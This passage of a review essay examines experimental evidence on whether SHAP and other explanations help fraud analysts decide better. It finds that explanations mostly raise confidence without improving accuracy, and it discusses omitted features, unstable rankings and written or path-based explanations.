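Both experiments had only three analysts, the only ones available for this work. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned payments at random and got the same results when they repeated their main comparisons with statistical controls for differences between the analysts. These controls make it less likely that one unusually slow person caused the slowdown, but they can't show how another analyst would react or whether explanations would help a beginner more.

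The order of the stages is a more serious problem. The analysts always started with data only, then saw the score, then the explanations, so their improvement between the first two stages may be partly due to practice. In the second experiment, SHAP was the first explanation they saw, and the placebos came last.

Practice does not account well for the other main findings, though. It should have made the analysts faster in the explanation arms, but they became slower. It might have made them more confident over time, but their confidence fell again with the placebos at the end. Fatigue could partly explain both patterns, and only a random order would rule it out.

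#### Why did accuracy fall once and rise once?

Showing the score reduced accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and increased it by almost 6 in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest the results differed because the share of fraud differed. Analysts who expect 15% fraud will approve too many payments if half are fraudulent, which probably explains why they caught so little fraud in the first experiment.

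But the share of fraud isn't enough to explain the reversal. If the analysts had caught fraud and declined legitimate payments at the same rates as in the first experiment, but in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would still have been lower with the score (about 72%) than with data only (about 77%). Chance may explain much of the rest, because the first experiment had only 200 payments in each of these arms. The option to escalate may also have changed how the analysts handled difficult payments.

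### Students who review alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) had already found something similar with 159 participants, mostly students. They judged whether a random forest was right to classify cases as positive. This resembles fraud review, but the tasks concerned incomes and school grades.

In the first of two experiments, 102 students judged each case without SHAP and then again with it. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues found no significant difference, and their equivalence test rejected a true difference of more than five points in either direction. This is stronger evidence of little benefit than the retailer experiments provide, although it applies to students and a model with five features. The students had also committed to an answer before they saw SHAP,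 which may have made them reluctant to change it.

The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each participant half the cases with SHAP and half without. It had 57 participants and a model with 13 features. SHAP again had no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort, but it changed what people thought about. In one case, 2 of the 20 people without an explanation mentioned a student's absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who saw SHAP. Weerts and colleagues found similar shifts in five of the fourteen cases.

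So SHAP can draw attention to a feature that people would otherwise overlook, but this helps only if the feature indicates whether the model is right. In the first experiment, participants mostly based their judgments on the case itself and the model's confidence. When they found a SHAP explanation counterintuitive, some mentally adjusted that confidence up or down.

### Insurance fraud and the readiness to believe

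If explanations make people more confident without improving their decisions, that is especially worrying if people would believe any explanation. Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018), in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, saw signs of such readiness to believe at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. The company had about 40,000 sick-leave insurance policies, only 129 of them labeled as fraudulent. Its model combined 100 random forests with 500 trees each.

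Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards for the fraud team. One showed feature contributions, calculated as in TreeInterpreter, and curves of how the prediction would change as one feature varied. The other showed simple rules taken from the trees. The three techniques identified different features as important for the same policy.

Five fraud experts were very positive about the dashboards. They and the company's data scientists trusted the explanations despite the contradictions, even when the researchers encouraged them to doubt. The experts also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. The paper reports that the dashboards dramatically sped up the work, but it gives no timings or comparison with work done without explanations, so the experts' enthusiasm is weak evidence that the dashboards helped.

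The contradictions don't necessarily mean that two of the techniques were wrong. Most of the curves were almost flat because this model's predictions barely changed unless several features changed together. A feature can therefore get a large contribution along the trees' paths and still have a flat curve. For example, a new device can seem irrelevant when a foreign card would trigger the alert anyway.

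Collaris and colleagues also noticed that the model had several "strategies" for detecting fraud, which an average over all policies hides. This suggests that importance varied from policy to policy, but they didn't measure by how much. They also warn against the opposite mistake of assuming from one policy's explanation that the model works the same way for others.

A related project at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, combined SHAP with a display of similar past alerts. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), four fraud analysts rated its usefulness at 5.64 out of 7. The retailer's analysts also rated explanations highly, so the score is little evidence of whether Rabobank's analysts would catch more fraud.

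### A larger study in 2026

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Their 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from a private set of real payments and four public datasets on topics such as credit risk and maternal health. The test compared giving reviewers no explanation with giving them one from each of eight versions of SHAP, which differ in how they replace features treated as unknown.

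This design fixes the main weakness of the retailer experiments. Each participant saw cases with and without explanations in a randomized design and didn't know which version of SHAP they were seeing. The display was the same for every version, so only the content of the explanation could make one work better than another. The statistical model also accounted for case difficulty and reviewer experience.

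None of the eight versions improved accuracy, but explanations consistently made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Their concern is reasonable, although greater confidence is harmful only if it leads people to check less or accept more of the model's mistakes.

They also checked whether removal tests, or measures of how much an explanation concentrates on a few features, predict which explanations people find clear or useful. Neither did so reliably. A bank that chooses an explanation method for its score on removal tests may get the more faithful one, but it shouldn't expect its analysts to make better decisions.

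The main analysis pools professionals with other participants, and fraud review with quite different tasks, so it could partly hide a benefit limited to experienced analysts reviewing real payments. Still, the finding agrees with the second retailer experiment and comes from more than ten times as many people.

### Ten columns out of 445

Even a correct explanation may leave out much of what affected a score. The retailer's analysts saw only six of 111 features. In *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, Uddin (2026) measured how much a short list can omit. Uddin trained several models on a public dataset of 590,540 online payments with 445 columns, then explained the models' scores for 1,000 fraudulent payments. Replacing the ten highest-ranked columns with values from other payments removed 56% of the total effect on XGBoost's score and 38% for an LSTM, a neural network that also reads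 the card's earlier payments. Replacing ten random columns removed only about 2%.

So the short list picks out important columns but omits almost half of what drives an XGBoost alert and more than half of what drives an LSTM alert. An analyst who finds the listed reasons weak might dismiss an alert for which the other 435 columns provide good grounds. As in other removal tests, the exact percentages depend on the replacement values.

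The lists can also change for reasons an analyst can't see. Tiny random changes to the numerical columns replaced about two of the ten columns in an XGBoost explanation. The LSTM's explanations hardly changed, and they were also the most stable when Uddin retrained the models. But XGBoost detected fraud far better, so a bank would not want the LSTM.

Different explainers can also give different lists for the same model. In an earlier study, *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) compared two versions of SHAP on an LSTM. The two versions' feature rankings on 200 payments had a correlation of only 0.49. Uddin has since withdrawn that study's results for its combined model and revised its finding that the LSTM's explanations were unstable, so this figure deserves less weight than the disagreements at the retailer.

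Uddin also tested whether a computer could make better use of explanations than people do. The combined model weighted XGBoost and the LSTM for each payment according to how well their SHAP explanations agreed. It did not clearly outperform XGBoost alone. When the explanations agreed, XGBoost was slightly more likely to have caught the fraud, but the link was too weak to help an analyst much in deciding which alerts to believe.

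### Explanations in sentences

Some newer systems replace the list of features with written text. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes one that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Three full-time analysts used it for a month and said the texts explained why an alert was risky and drew their attention to warning signs they didn't usually monitor.

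The study compared the whole system with an older one based on fixed rules, so both the detection method and the explanations changed. Any improvement could come from better alerts rather than from the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same objection to a 2018 study in which anesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP than with neither. That study had no condition with only the model's prediction, so we can't tell what SHAP added.

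Another alternative is to show how money moved between accounts. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations based on these paths to lists of features. They said that with a list, they had to work out the suspect's intentions themselves. Paths may well suit investigators better, but the study collected only ratings, and at the retailer ratings rose while decisions did not improve.

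Written explanations also make it easier to mistake a convincing account for a good decision. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigates payments and writes down its reasons. The agent gave too much weight to how closely a payment resembled earlier cases. The paper advises companies to compare such an agent's verdicts with a simple cut-off on the fraud score before they assume it adds anything. The test covered one run on artificial data, so this error may not be typical, but the advice is easy to follow.

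### Information the analyst doesn't already have

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a general reason why explanations often fail to help. The paper uses decision theory to calculate how much an explanation could improve on people's own judgments, and it reanalyzes experiments in which people judged texts with the help of a model. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive texts, but barely helped them judge whether a review was positive, because in that task the explanations contained little information that readers hadn't already used.

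Fraud review at the retailer looks more like the second task. The analysts already have the payment's details and the model's score on screen, so a list of six features mostly repeats those details. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts. The list shows which details the model relied on, but that helps only if the analyst knows when the model is wrong to rely on them.

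In interviews after the second experiment, the analysts said they wanted to know how reliable similar explanations had been for earlier payments, and whether the reasons matched their team's past decisions. They also wanted the important details in one window so they wouldn't have to scroll. In their normal work they find out which decisions were wrong, but the experiment gave them no feedback, so they had little chance to learn when to trust an explanation.

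*Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends testing people without explanations first and then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. For the retailer, that could mean collecting the frauds that analysts approve despite a high score and checking which facts would have changed their minds. Highlighting those facts might help if they were already on the screen, but if they weren't, no ranking of the existing features would be enough.
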